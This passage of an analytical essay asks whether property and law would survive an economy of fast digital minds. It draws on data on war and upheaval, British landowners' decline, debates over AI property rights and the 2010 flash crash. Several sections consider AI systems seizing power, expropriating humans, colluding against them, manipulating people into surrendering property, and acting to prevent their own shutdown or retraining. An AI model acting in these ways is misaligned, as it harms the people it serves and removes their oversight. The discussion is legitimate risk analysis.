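Upheavals clearly make further upheavals more likely, contrary to another of the exponential formula's assumptions. Djuve and colleagues found two long periods of frequent breakdowns, from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, each followed by a quieter one. In the full model of Elkins and colleagues, a coup roughly doubles the risk that a country replaces its constitution, and each new constitution that a neighbouring country has adopted within the past five years raises it by about 12%.

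Clustering makes quiet years more common because the same number of upheavals falls in fewer years. If ten upheavals a year came in groups of five, there would be two groups a year on average, and the chance of a year with no upheavals would rise from 0.005% to 14%. Over 50 years, clustering hardly matters, because people would still face about a hundred groups.

Spreading wealth across countries, an ordinary way to protect it, works less well when upheavals come in waves. If three countries each have an independent 5% chance of upheaval in a given year, upheaval strikes all three together about once in 8,000 years. In a year like 1848, when the chance is 20% in each, the chance of upheaval in all three is one in 125, even before counting how one revolution sets off the next. Digital minds that run on shared infrastructure might be more exposed to such simultaneous losses. Bostrom and Shulman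 think much of the expected damage from cyberattacks could come from rare events in which one attack hits many targets with the same weakness.

### Different causes, different rates

The historical value of λ reflects human leaders, armies and poverty, and upheaval in a society of digital minds could have quite different causes. Elkins and colleagues trace most constitutional replacements to leaders who want to do something the constitution forbids, often during a war or another crisis. They found that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend, because a leader can then change the rules without replacing the whole constitution. A constitution that is easier to amend than most has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that is harder to amend than most. If the risk is constant over time, those figures correspond to about 0.7% and 4% a year, so this design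 choice cut the risk roughly sixfold. Cutting the risk from 1% to one in 475,000 would mean dividing it by nearly 5,000.

Flexibility may also preserve a constitution without preserving the rights in it. Ginsburg and Melton, as The Local reports, credit the longevity of Norway's constitution to how easily it can be amended. If a majority of digital citizens used an easy amendment rule to abolish human property, the constitution would survive but would no longer protect what humans own. People who depend on a particular clause need it to be hard to change, but the historical evidence suggests that making it so leaves the whole constitution more likely to fall.

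Other evidence is more encouraging. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes break down more often when incomes are low, when growth is slow or negative, and when the regime is partly democratic and partly autocratic. An economy of fast minds would presumably be rich and growing quickly, which points to a lower λ. But the link with income weakens once they control for lasting differences between countries, and their data contain nothing like an economy that doubles every month. Digital rulers need not die of old age, but this would probably help only slightly, since a leader's natural death is the least common cause of breakdown in their data.

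Bostrom and Shulman expect some incentives for war to grow stronger. An army that massacres a human population destroys most of what the country could produce, but an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over a working economy. If victims can't tell who attacked them, they can't deter the attacker by threatening to retaliate. Such threats may also fail against groups whose members are all willing to die for a common goal.

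They also suggest ways AI could prevent wars. Military rivals sometimes overestimate their own strength and end up in wars that harm both sides more than they expected, and trustworthy AI advisers could correct such mistakes. AI could also settle disputes about whether one side has broken a treaty. But a lower λ would not always be good for people. Better technology for coordination and control could make despots almost impossible to overthrow. Revolutions would then become rare, but the despot could still seize anyone's property.

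## Whether wars depend on the speed of thought

Bostrom and Shulman's argument depends on upheavals keeping pace with subjective time. In an online discussion in 2023 or early 2024, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, questioned whether wars would do so. He had posted the outline of an essay arguing that AI systems were unlikely to seize power by force. Competing systems of similar strength would hold each other back, he wrote. Even a system that could win would usually do better by trading within a legal order that developed from the present one, because wars are wasteful and the attacker may lose. He accepted that revolutions happen, and put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10%.

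One commenter objected that 50 years was a strange unit because, if AI took off within 30 years, those 50 years might contain as much history as several thousand years did in the past. Another reader asked whether Barnett meant calendar or subjective years.

The choice makes a large difference to his estimate. A 10% risk over 50 years is about 0.2% a year. If s stays at 1 for 30 years and then jumps to 100 for the other 20, the half-century contains 2,030 subjective years. At 0.2% per subjective year, the total risk is about 99%. If s jumps only to 10, the total is 38%.

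Barnett conceded that the point was roughly correct. But he remembered that someone had looked through a dataset of wars and found little sign that wars became more frequent as economies grew, so he thought calendar time might be the better measure. The commenter replied that economic growth had never made anyone's experience run ten times faster.

### Three possible mechanisms

Barnett then asked why AI should make history go faster. He could think of three reasons: AI systems might run at higher subjective speeds, make the economy grow faster, or lead to more good decisions per year.

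He thought subjective speed was the wrong measure because wars come from decisions. He also doubted that AI systems would run much faster than people. GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5, but many users preferred it because its answers were better. He guessed that for the most complex and important decisions, people would keep trading speed for quality until AI systems worked within one or two orders of magnitude of human speed. For some decisions, AI might even be slower than a person. Growth and the number of decisions had both already risen a great deal, the second largely because there were more people, but war had not become much more common.

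The commenter replied that redefining a year as ten trips around the sun would give each year ten times as many good decisions, but also ten times as many wars. The commenter thought fast AI would be much more like this case than like past growth, because it would speed up cognition about 1,000 times, whereas past growth had barely changed how quickly governments make large strategic decisions. A bigger population needs more coordination, and meetings take about as long as they always have. The pace of such decisions might have changed by a factor of three in either direction, but that would be hard to detect among everything else that affects war, especially with so few wars to count.

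The comparison to a year that lasts ten trips around the sun is circular, because such a year contains ten times as much of everything, including harvests, marching and shipbuilding. This is equivalent to setting p, the fraction of the work that gets faster in Amdahl's law, to 1. Fast AI, however, would speed up only the steps that consist of thinking.

Barnett's appeal to history has a different weakness: past growth came almost entirely from adding people who thought at the old speed. Ten cabinets that each meet once a week make as many decisions as one cabinet that meets ten times a week, but only the cabinet that meets more often finishes a quarrel sooner. History therefore gives direct evidence about whether richer and more populous worlds fight more often, but much weaker evidence about worlds with faster leaders.

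### How often wars begin

Barnett did not name the dataset he remembered, but one from the widely used Correlates of War project fits his description. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed the project's list of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, with gaps ranging from zero to 18 years.

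Clauset tested a claim that the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson made in the 1940s, that a new war is equally likely to begin in any year. If Richardson was right, the gaps between wars should follow a particular distribution, with short gaps common and long ones rare. The real gaps did not fit that distribution exactly, but 13% of the histories Clauset simulated from the model fit it at least as badly, so he could not reject a constant rate.

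Over the same 180 years, world population grew about sixfold and income per head, by the commenter's estimate, grew 10 to 30 times, so total output grew at least 60 times. If wars had grown in proportion, the last decades of the record would contain about 60 times as many wars per year as the first. Clauset calls the apparent stability "a profound mystery", because communication, technology and the number of states had changed so much. Barnett remembered correctly on the narrow point that growth by itself does not bring more frequent wars.

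The commenter was also right that wars are too few to reveal a modest effect. From 1823 to 1939 there were 19 wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. Even this drop could be chance. Clauset simulated histories in which the causes of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a peace at least as long and as quiet. The lull would have to last about another century before he could confidently rule out chance.

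A large effect would be easier to see. If we split a record of 95 wars into two equal periods, chance alone will rarely give one period more than about 1.5 times as many wars as the other. A threefold rise, which the commenter thought would not show up in the data, would put about 24 wars in the first half and 71 in the second. Clauset's test uses the gaps between wars and is less sensitive to a slow trend than this comparison, but he concludes that the process cannot have changed dramatically since the Second World War. The more serious problem is that several changes may have cancelled each other out. Nuclear weapons, trade and alliances could have lowered the rate of war while faster decisions raised it. Clauset suggests that peace among the European powers may have offset more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

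Counts of smaller conflicts do show a rise. The economic historians Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf found 3,168 conflicts between pairs of countries from 1870 to 2001, including displays of force as well as its use, with an upward trend of about 2% a year, according to The Journalist's Resource. Over 131 years, that rate multiplies the annual number by about 13, which at first looks like good evidence that history has sped up.

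Most of the increase probably came from growth in the number of countries, which rose from 47 to 187 in that period, according to the University of Warwick. Harrison commented that more pairs of countries had clashed because there were more pairs. Forty-seven countries can form 1,081 pairs, and 187 can form 17,391, about 16 times as many. So an average pair clashed slightly less often at the end of the period than at the beginning, although messages, troops and weapons moved much faster by then. Clauset warns against reading too much into per-pair figures, because they treat every pair as equally likely to fight. Most of the new pairs were probably countries far apart with nothing to fight about.

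Gleditsch and Pickering (2013), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, rejected Harrison and Wolf's conclusion. They found that wars between states had become rarer, and argued that the militarized disputes Harrison and Wolf counted are not wars. Sending a warship as a show of force is a much smaller decision than invading. Faster communication could make shows of force more common without affecting the number of invasions.

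The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also counted uses of force short of war, such as missile strikes and border skirmishes, because any of them could start a war. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his main result that, leaving aside jumps during the two world wars, the median rate at which conflicts began quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then abruptly fell by more than half. He told the Mershon Center at Ohio State University that he could find no downward trend in at least 200 years apart from that fall, which puts him at odds with Gleditsch and Pickering. *Trends in International Warfare*, his research project's page, reports that patterns of international order strongly influence how often conflicts begin.

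The fall in the rate of conflict after the Cold War counts against the idea that wars follow the speed of communication, since it came just as the internet was spreading. A change in relations between the great powers affected the rate more within a few years than any technology had visibly done in decades. But faster minds might change those relations faster. The Cold War order lasted about 45 years. At s = 100, 45 subjective years take less than six calendar months, and if fast minds made and broke alliances at that pace, the rate of conflict could rise and fall steeply within a single year. We can't learn from the war records whether they would, because people at s = 1 ran every alliance in them.

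### Faster messages, same minds

The telegraph offers a partial test, because it made diplomatic messages travel much faster without making diplomats think faster. In June 1812 the British government decided to lift trade restrictions that were among the main American grievances, but Congress declared war before the news could cross the Atlantic. The war's Battle of New Orleans took place two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent. After a lasting telegraph cable connected Europe and North America in 1866, such news could arrive the same day.

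Faster messages might have prevented a war in 1812, but they may have helped to start one in 1914. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum of 23 July, and within 12 days five great powers were at war. Ministers had to respond to telegrams from several capitals at once, often before they had worked out what the previous ones meant. This is an example of the outrunning claim at human speed, because events moved faster than governments could deliberate even though nobody was thinking any faster than in 1812.

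The slow part of the 1914 crisis came before the ultimatum, which Austria-Hungary delivered 25 days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The telegraph could not shorten the time Austria-Hungary's leaders spent seeking German support, winning over the reluctant Hungarian prime minister, and waiting for the French president to end a visit to Russia.

Later crises did not get steadily shorter either. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 took 13 days from when President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles to the announcement that they would be withdrawn. Its last stages moved so quickly that Moscow broadcast its final offer over the radio to save time, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. Yet after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American-led coalition took five and a half months to attack, although its leaders could telephone one another. The coalition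 needed much of that time to move several hundred thousand soldiers and their equipment to the Gulf.

A handful of famous crises can't establish a trend. A proper test would need the lengths of hundreds of crises, including the many that ended quietly. But these cases do show that once messages were almost instant, governments spent the time reaching agreement among themselves and moving armies. Fast minds could reach agreement much sooner. Moving armies would remain a bottleneck in any war that needs ships and soldiers, though hardly in one that digital minds fight by breaking into each other's computers.

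Faster communication seems to have had little effect on how often wars begin. Over the period Clauset's record covers, the time to get a message from London to Washington fell from weeks to seconds, a speedup of far more than a thousandfold. If the frequency of wars had grown with even the tenth root of a thousandfold speedup, it would have doubled. A doubling is about the smallest effect that could be detected in 95 wars, and Clauset's analysis shows no sign of one. Braumoeller's count, which includes many more events, also suggests that the effect was small. Uses of force stayed roughly level until the end of the First World War, while telegraph lines were spreading around the world, and began to climb only afterwards, when the number of states was growing.

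Messages can become thousands of times faster without visibly changing how often states go to war. This is a problem for the strong claim, at least as applied to wars between states. Faster messages probably have little effect on the number of wars because they shorten quarrels but don't create new ones. States fight over borders, successions and the growing strength of rivals, which mostly change at the speed of physical processes and human lives.

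What fast minds would quarrel about therefore matters as much as how quickly they would quarrel. If their disputes concern land, power stations and chip factories, new disputes would arise about as fast as someone can build or exhaust them. If they mostly concern contracts, debts and promises between digital minds, new disputes could arise at the pace of the minds' subjective time, and the commenter's comparison with a longer year would be much closer to the truth.

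### How fast current models decide

Barnett also argued that AI systems might not think very fast. He saw a trend towards human speed as models became more capable. The commenter expected that for many applications people would come to prefer models that write much faster than humans, even if the quality was somewhat lower.

The commenter's prediction has held up well. The coding model that OpenAI serves at over 1,200 tokens a second writes nearly 500 times as fast as a quick typist, and OpenAI offers it because programmers dislike waiting. Barnett had granted that some uses would favor speed, but his claim was about the hardest and most important ones. The market has partly supported that claim. Since 2024, developers have sold reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, and users accept waits of minutes or more because the answers are better.

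A model that takes a long time to answer may still be thinking quickly. Suppose a reasoning model writes 30,000 tokens of working at 50 tokens a second. The user waits ten minutes, while the typist would need more than three hours to write as much. On hardware that runs at 1,200 tokens a second, the model could write 720,000 tokens in the same ten minutes, or about 80 hours of typing. The model would then write 480 times as fast as the typist instead of 20 times, but the user would wait just as long for an answer.

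So both sides may be right. Minds could become very fast and spend most of the gain on thinking longer about each decision. On Barnett's view, the frequency of wars depends on decisions, so such a world would not go to war much more often than ours, even if its minds experienced many more subjective years.

The commenter doubted that things would stay in that balance, because at some point another hour of thought improves a decision too little to justify waiting. The commenter also argued that an economy that doubles every few weeks must design and build things extremely fast, which requires far faster thinking. Barnett answered that physical limits could also favor slow models, since people will build large, slow ones if physics permits them to be very useful. Hanson's account also weakens the link between growth and speed of thought, since he attributes the monthly doublings he describes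 mainly to factories that copy themselves.

Barnett's estimate is open to doubt even within his own range. One to two orders of magnitude is an s of 10 to 100, the values that raised his 10% to 38% and 99%. Even if AI systems think at only 100 times human speed, a 50-year forecast in calendar time requires a further assumption. Barnett must assume that the record of wars applies to a world whose leaders think that fast, although it comes entirely from a world whose leaders thought at human speed.

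His examples of important work were running a company and building things, where a better plan is usually worth some delay. In a military crisis, the opponent sets the deadline. In 1914 the general staffs pressed for early mobilisation because they feared what would happen if the enemy mobilised first. At Barnett's speeds, a decision that takes a human cabinet a week would take an AI system about two to 17 hours. If a rival system could reach a slightly worse decision in ten minutes and act on it at once, its opponent would have a strong reason to cut its own deliberation short.

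## Landowners in the Industrial Revolution and the security of property

People can lose control of an economy without a war or the seizure of their property. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, Britain's landed aristocracy owned much of the country's wealth and dominated both houses of Parliament. By the middle of the twentieth century it had lost both positions, although no government had confiscated its estates. The economy had changed faster than in any earlier period, even though people thought no faster than before.

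In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge used this history to argue against a popular view of the future in which AI does the work and people stay in charge because they own the capital. He argued that if owning capital were enough, the aristocracy should have gained more from industry than anyone else. Factories, canals and railways needed enormous investments, and landowners had both the money and the political power.

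### Why owning land was not enough

Part of Millidge's explanation is that capital changed form. Before industry, it was mostly farmland, and everyone in a district knew roughly what a field would yield. Factories were riskier, but they paid much better and could expand far more, so industrialists who started with little overtook families who had owned land for centuries. With AI, the most valuable assets may be computing power, AI systems or something that doesn't exist yet, and owning today's assets doesn't guarantee a share in them.

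An owner could try to hold a small piece of everything, as an index fund does. Millidge doubts that this works during rapid change, because most of the growth goes to firms too new to be in any index. Such firms may not want outside money. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one mill or mine and paid for the next out of profits, and founders of successful websites have kept large stakes because they also needed little outside money.

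Delay also costs far more when growth is fast. Suppose an owner keeps her savings in cash for six months while she works out what to buy. If the economy doubles every 15 years, she falls about 2% behind someone whose investments grew as fast as the economy. If it doubles every month, she ends up with a sixty-fourth as much as the other investor.

Newcomers also gain when owners can't tell what their property is worth to somebody else. A landlord whose field earns £100 a year as farmland may let it for £150 to a manufacturer who would have paid £1,000. The manufacturer keeps the other £850 and can put it into another factory. Millidge argues that landlords had taken nearly everything their farm tenants could spare because they could predict a harvest, but they couldn't predict what a factory would produce. AIs that run businesses humans don't understand could build up capital in the same way.

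British landlords with coal under their land found a partial remedy by charging a royalty on every ton. This gave them a share in industrial growth without requiring them to understand industry. People might similarly charge a fee on every unit of electricity or computing power that AIs use.

Finally, managers know more about a company than its shareholders do, especially shareholders with small stakes in many companies. The speed of thought directly affects this gap. If a company's managers run at s = 1,000 and it reports quarterly, 250 subjective years pass for them between reports. The shareholders could keep their legal rights long after losing any practical control.

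### How quickly a share shrinks

Millidge also argues that unless the existing owners capture all new wealth, newcomers gain a share of the economy, and that share compounds. He suggests that even a 1% leak would be enough. If owners lose 1% of their share each time the economy doubles, they keep 0.99ⁿ of it after n doublings, and half is gone after 69 doublings. That would take about 1,035 years if the economy doubled every 15 years, Hanson's figure for today's economy, and less than six years if it doubled every month.

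In this calculation, the loss depends on how fast the economy doubles, not on the speed ratio. People would lose their share just as quickly at s = 1 if the economy doubled every month. If it doubled every 15 years, they would keep almost all of their share for a human lifetime, even alongside minds at s = 1,000.

But a loss of 1% per doubling is too small to support Millidge's conclusion. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If energy use rose in step with output, then after about 44 doublings the economy would need all the power the Sun gives off, and the original owners would still hold 64% of their original share. Growth would probably have to slow before they lost half.

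The argument therefore works only if more of the new wealth goes to people other than existing owners, and Millidge thinks it does. He guesses that existing owners capture less than half of it, though he gives no data. Suppose they start with all the wealth and capture exactly half of the new wealth. If total wealth doubles from 1 to 2, they own 1.5, so their share falls from 100% to 75%.

| Share lost per doubling | Doublings until half is gone | At 15 years per doubling | At one month per doubling | Share left after ten doublings |
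|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 1,035 years | 5.7 years | 90% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 99 years | 6.6 months | 35% |
| 25% | 2.4 | 36 years | 2.4 months | 6% |

As with the humans in Hanson's em economy, a shrinking share can still grow in value. Even in the last row, the owners are 58 times richer after ten doublings. Millidge expects most people to live better than they do now, just as a modestly rich person today has comforts that no medieval lord had. He also expects humans to keep political power longer than economic power, at least on Earth, and expects welfare states to pass some of the new wealth to people who no longer work.

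### The decline of the British landed class

British history suggests that leaks can be large. The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up nearly two thirds of the country's wealth in the early eighteenth century and less than 2% three centuries later. Output doubled about seven times over that period, so farmland lost an average of nearly 40% of its remaining share with each doubling. Landowners lost less, since many of them also owned mines, town property and railway shares.

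Landowners also stayed rich and powerful long after industry overtook farming, which it did by the 1820s. Until about 1880, more than half of Britain's richest people were landowners. According to government returns from the 1870s, roughly 7,000 people owned four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and landed families still supplied most members of the House of Commons.

The decline then came quickly. American grain arrived by railway and steamship, the price of wheat more than halved between 1877 and 1894, and rents fell with it. The reform of 1884 gave many farm labourers the vote, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919.

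Output doubled three or four times in the about 130 years between the first cotton mills and 1911. At one doubling a month, the same growth would take less than four months. Political change probably couldn't have kept up. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, with decades of campaigning in between. The state taxed an estate only when its owner died, and no landowner lived through the whole decline.

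The delay gave landowners time to defend themselves. From 1815 to 1846 they used Parliament to tax imported grain, which kept up the price of their own. If political change continued to take decades while economic change took months, people could keep control of the law long after they had lost most of the economy, and could tax the newcomers to support themselves. But the newcomers would have a much stronger reason to get around the law than British manufacturers did, since they would wait through hundreds of doublings of the economy for a reform that manufacturers got within one or two.

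In Britain itself the change was mostly peaceful, but cavalry killed at least 15 people at a meeting for parliamentary reform in Manchester in 1819, and rioters burned part of Bristol in 1831. The Lords accepted the reforms of 1832 and 1911 only after the government threatened to have the king appoint enough new lords to outvote them.

Landowners lost their land much more violently in Ireland than in Britain, though the same Parliament governed both. Irish tenants began a campaign of rent strikes and attacks in 1879, and the state eventually lent them the money to buy out their landlords. Between 1920 and 1923, during the war of independence and the civil war, armed groups burned more than 200 country houses. Most Irish tenants were Catholic and most large landlords were Protestant, so many tenants saw their landlords as a foreign ruling class. This is a worrying precedent for human owners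 in an economy of AIs, because they would differ from the AIs in much more than religion.

### Who is allowed to own things

Millidge's leak depends on newcomers who can keep what they earn. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge, as summarised by the blog Astral Codex Ten, instead forecasts a future without such newcomers. In this forecast, AI does all the work, including founding companies, so nobody can get rich by working. Everyone has equally good AI investment advisers and earns the same return, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and the distribution of wealth on the eve of advanced AI becomes permanent.

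Astral Codex Ten lists several reasons to doubt this, such as fortunes being divided among many children. Another, which it considers fairly likely, is that governments will tax large fortunes until they grow more slowly than the economy. Even so, owners in this forecast don't face competition from AIs, because AIs own no property.

The two forecasts differ mainly over the legal status of AIs. Keeping AIs as property stops the leak, but it gives them no stake in the law that protects human owners. Several writers therefore argue that people would be safer if AIs could own things too, even if that diluted human owners' share.

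### Why an AI might leave human property alone

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property would have something to lose in a revolution. He would let them earn wages, make contracts and own assets once they have lasting goals of their own. He accepts that human labour may become worthless and expects AIs to own most property eventually. But he argues that an AI that helped expropriate humans would make property less secure for everyone and might be expropriated next.

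In an interview with Daniel Filan for the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska, whose property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to remove Alaskans' rights, and they would win any war. Assadi thinks the main deterrent is the loss of trust that would follow, since people who expect to be robbed have little reason to work or invest. His historical example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, where he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% after the Bolsheviks seized land and factories.

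But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks attacked private property in general. A better test would be a government that robbed one group and left the rest alone. Henry VIII did this between 1536 and 1541, when he closed some 800 English monasteries, took their land and sold much of it to nobles and gentry. The economy did not collapse, and many of the buyers' families kept the land for centuries, so part of the landed class's secure property came from an expropriation. The Crown went on to seize some other religious endowments, but most owners outside the Church could see that their property would not be taken next.

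Assadi recognises that AIs might agree on a new rule that protected their own property and left humans out. He considers three such rules, the first being that a single dominant AI owns everything. He concedes that his argument fails here, because that AI would have no equals whose trust it needs. Such an AI could arise if AIs improved their own software so quickly that one of them left all others behind. He gives this software explosion only a 5 to 10% chance, because research would have to speed up without new chips or new outside data.

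The second rule would protect only AIs that are much better than humans at cooperating. Assadi doubts that they would be good enough to do without ordinary property rights. Rational agents still hide information and break promises, and neural networks are too opaque for an AI to prove its intentions by sharing its code. Large differences in sophistication also don't usually lead to theft. For example, Amazon doesn't take the carts of people who sell ice cream on the beach, even though they understand little of how Amazon works.

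The third rule would protect AIs simply because they are AIs. Assadi answers that few of the possible ways to divide the world into two camps lead to war, and that a division between humans and AIs would become natural mainly if people kept AIs as slaves. He expects AIs to work alongside humans under the same law for a long time, because their skills will develop unevenly, and to depend on that law by the time they no longer need human help. This is close to Hanson's case for shared law, but Assadi adds that AIs will fear their own successors.

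### Gains from trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes similar rights but relies on trade between humans and AIs. They argue that under present law, a company will want to shut down or retrain any AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI will want to prevent this. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

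If AIs can make enforceable contracts, the two sides can make small trades instead. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have more than 5,000 and are better off than they would be after even a successful surprise attack. A single treaty against war would not work, because the winner of a war would control the courts.

The model ignores impatience, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just raise the number of trades required. But if each trade is worth only a fraction d of the one before, even an endless series is worth at most 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. This is a serious problem with fast minds, because a human who trades once a day with an AI at s = 1,000 makes it wait 2.7 subjective years between trades. If the AI discounts the future by just 1% per subjective year, the whole series is worth about 110 to it. The payoffs are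 only illustrative, and people could make larger trades or use fast agents of their own, but an AI would need either great patience or a very profitable human partner.

Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might have something to sell even if AIs become better at everything. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because her half hour is worth $500. An AI might pay people to maintain its servers for the same reason.

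Whether an AI would do better to hire people or take their resources depends on what it lacks. If it is short of chips, hiring people makes sense because they can live without chips. If it is short of energy, people use up what it needs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to take the energy for itself. Assadi's argument does not have this weakness because it doesn't depend on humans being useful.

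### Could AIs make an exception for humans?

Filan's main objection on AXRP was that AIs could protect every AI that still did valuable work and take the property of humans, who did none. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will also be useless one day, and by then will have savings to protect. Even AIs at no risk would have to worry about weaker ones, which might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans robbed.

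Filan pointed out that this also tempts the strongest AIs to take over the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the hardware before it was taken. Neither has much evidence about how easily AIs could protect or wreck a data centre in such a conflict.

Filan also asked why people don't treat animals better, given that AIs might follow their example. Assadi replied that animals don't respect one another's lives either, and that most people have never thought about being replaced by something smarter. He said that AIs, by contrast, will have known from the start that better ones are coming.

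Simon Lermen also criticizes the idea that human property would survive. He describes property rights as entries in government databases that hold only as long as someone powerful enforces them, and argues that AIs could respect each other's claims without including humans in the agreement. They might not even have to break human law, because a clever enough AI could persuade people to sign their property away. Assadi's argument would give no protection in that case, since legal sales set no precedent for theft.

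Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book on superintelligence, that AIs could easily treat humans as an exception to the rule of law. People who see a farmer take eggs from his hen don't conclude that he will rob his neighbours. AIs might also be able to check one another's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, or jointly build a new AI that they all trust, neither of which humans could do.

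Such inspections would remove much of the uncertainty Assadi relies on, at least among AIs that exist at the same time. But they could not reassure an AI about successors that nobody has built yet. For that, the present AIs would also need to control what later ones are like. With that control, they could rob humans and still ensure that their successors would not rob them in turn.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* also compares human owners to mice that legally own a city full of people. Nobody could predict when the mice would lose control or what would replace them, only that the arrangement wouldn't last. That may be right, but the date matters a great deal to someone with 50 years to live. The British aristocracy kept a political position out of proportion to its economic role for most of a century.

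### When every AI expects to retire

Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He expects wars and revolutions to continue either way, and some people to lose their property in them. Much depends on how often a new generation of AIs overtakes the last one, because this determines how soon an AI must retire and how many generations could rob it afterward.

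Filan raised the second point in the interview. He applied Caplan's 0.5% chance of expropriation to each AI rather than each generation, and supposed that one attempt makes others more likely. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another. The table uses 0.5% per generation and ignores the effect of one attempt on others. It also shows how long each AI spends retired if it cares about keeping its property for 50 years.

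| A new generation every | Part of the 50 years an AI spends retired | Generations in 50 years | Chance that none expropriates humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 80% | 5 | 98% |
| 1 year | 98% | 50 | 78% |
| 1 month | 99.8% | 600 | 5% |

Faster obsolescence strengthens Assadi's argument at first, since an AI that is useful for one year has more reason to protect retirees than one that is useful for ten. But this effect soon levels off, because going from yearly to monthly generations barely lengthens an AI's retirement, while multiplying the number of dangerous moments by 12. For humans to have a 90% chance of keeping their property for 50 years with monthly generations, the risk per generation would have to be about one in 5,700.

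The risk per generation could fall over time, because each retiring generation joins the owners who want to keep the rule. After ten years of monthly generations, 120 groups of AIs would have a reason to defend it. These groups would be weaker than the newest AIs, so they would need some leverage over them, such as control of the power supply or chip production.

Successful manufacturers in Britain often bought country estates. This helped landowners, because the class replacing the aristocracy then had its own reasons to protect landed property. Parliament taxed the great estates heavily but did not confiscate them. However, British landowners had to survive only one transfer of power to a new class, and it took more than a century.

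AIs may also never retire. Filan thinks they will be easier to upgrade than people, and Assadi replied that people might be upgraded too. If only AIs can be upgraded, they would have little reason to expect that what happens to humans will later happen to them, and each upgrade would give them a new chance to reconsider whether human property was worth respecting.

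## Financial markets after trading became automatic

Human owners already share stock and futures exchanges with programs that act thousands of times faster than they do. These programs do much of the buying and selling, and they react to a price long before a person could read it. They aren't minds, and they are this fast only at one narrow task. But exchanges have property, contracts, rules and regulators, and American ones went from human speed to machine speed in about ten years. They therefore offer some evidence of what happens to human law when the activity it governs gets much faster.

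### From seconds to milliseconds

Until October 2006, people on a trading floor handled most trades in companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Brokers had to respect a better price quoted on the floor, even if the person quoting it was slow to honour it. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American stock markets, withdrew that protection from manual quotes, which helped to end the floor's dominance. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the NYSE took an average of 10.1 seconds to carry out a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. By then some exchanges responded in less than a millisecond.

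Competition encouraged traders to keep getting faster, because when two traders see the same bargain, only the faster one gets it. Anders Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), cites claims that a lead of one millisecond was worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Trading firms put their computers next to the exchanges' computers to shorten the cables.

While the NYSE became 14 times faster, the number of trades per day in its listed companies rose only 7.6-fold. The number of shares traded rose just 2.8-fold, because the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. The NYSE also went from handling 79% of trading in its listed stocks in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009. This was an upheaval for the exchange, but it did not affect shareholders' ownership of their shares.

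### The crash of 6 May 2010

The fullest account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures markets. Share prices had been falling that day on bad news about European debt. The crash itself began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

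At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, with people entering some of the orders by hand.

The first buyers probably included many high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding large positions for long. They soon resold. This raised trading volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts, and the price fell by about 3%.

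Then they began passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell another 1.7%, and standing offers to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. A final drop of more than 1% took about 500 milliseconds, according to the *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), given to a Senate subcommittee by the executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange.

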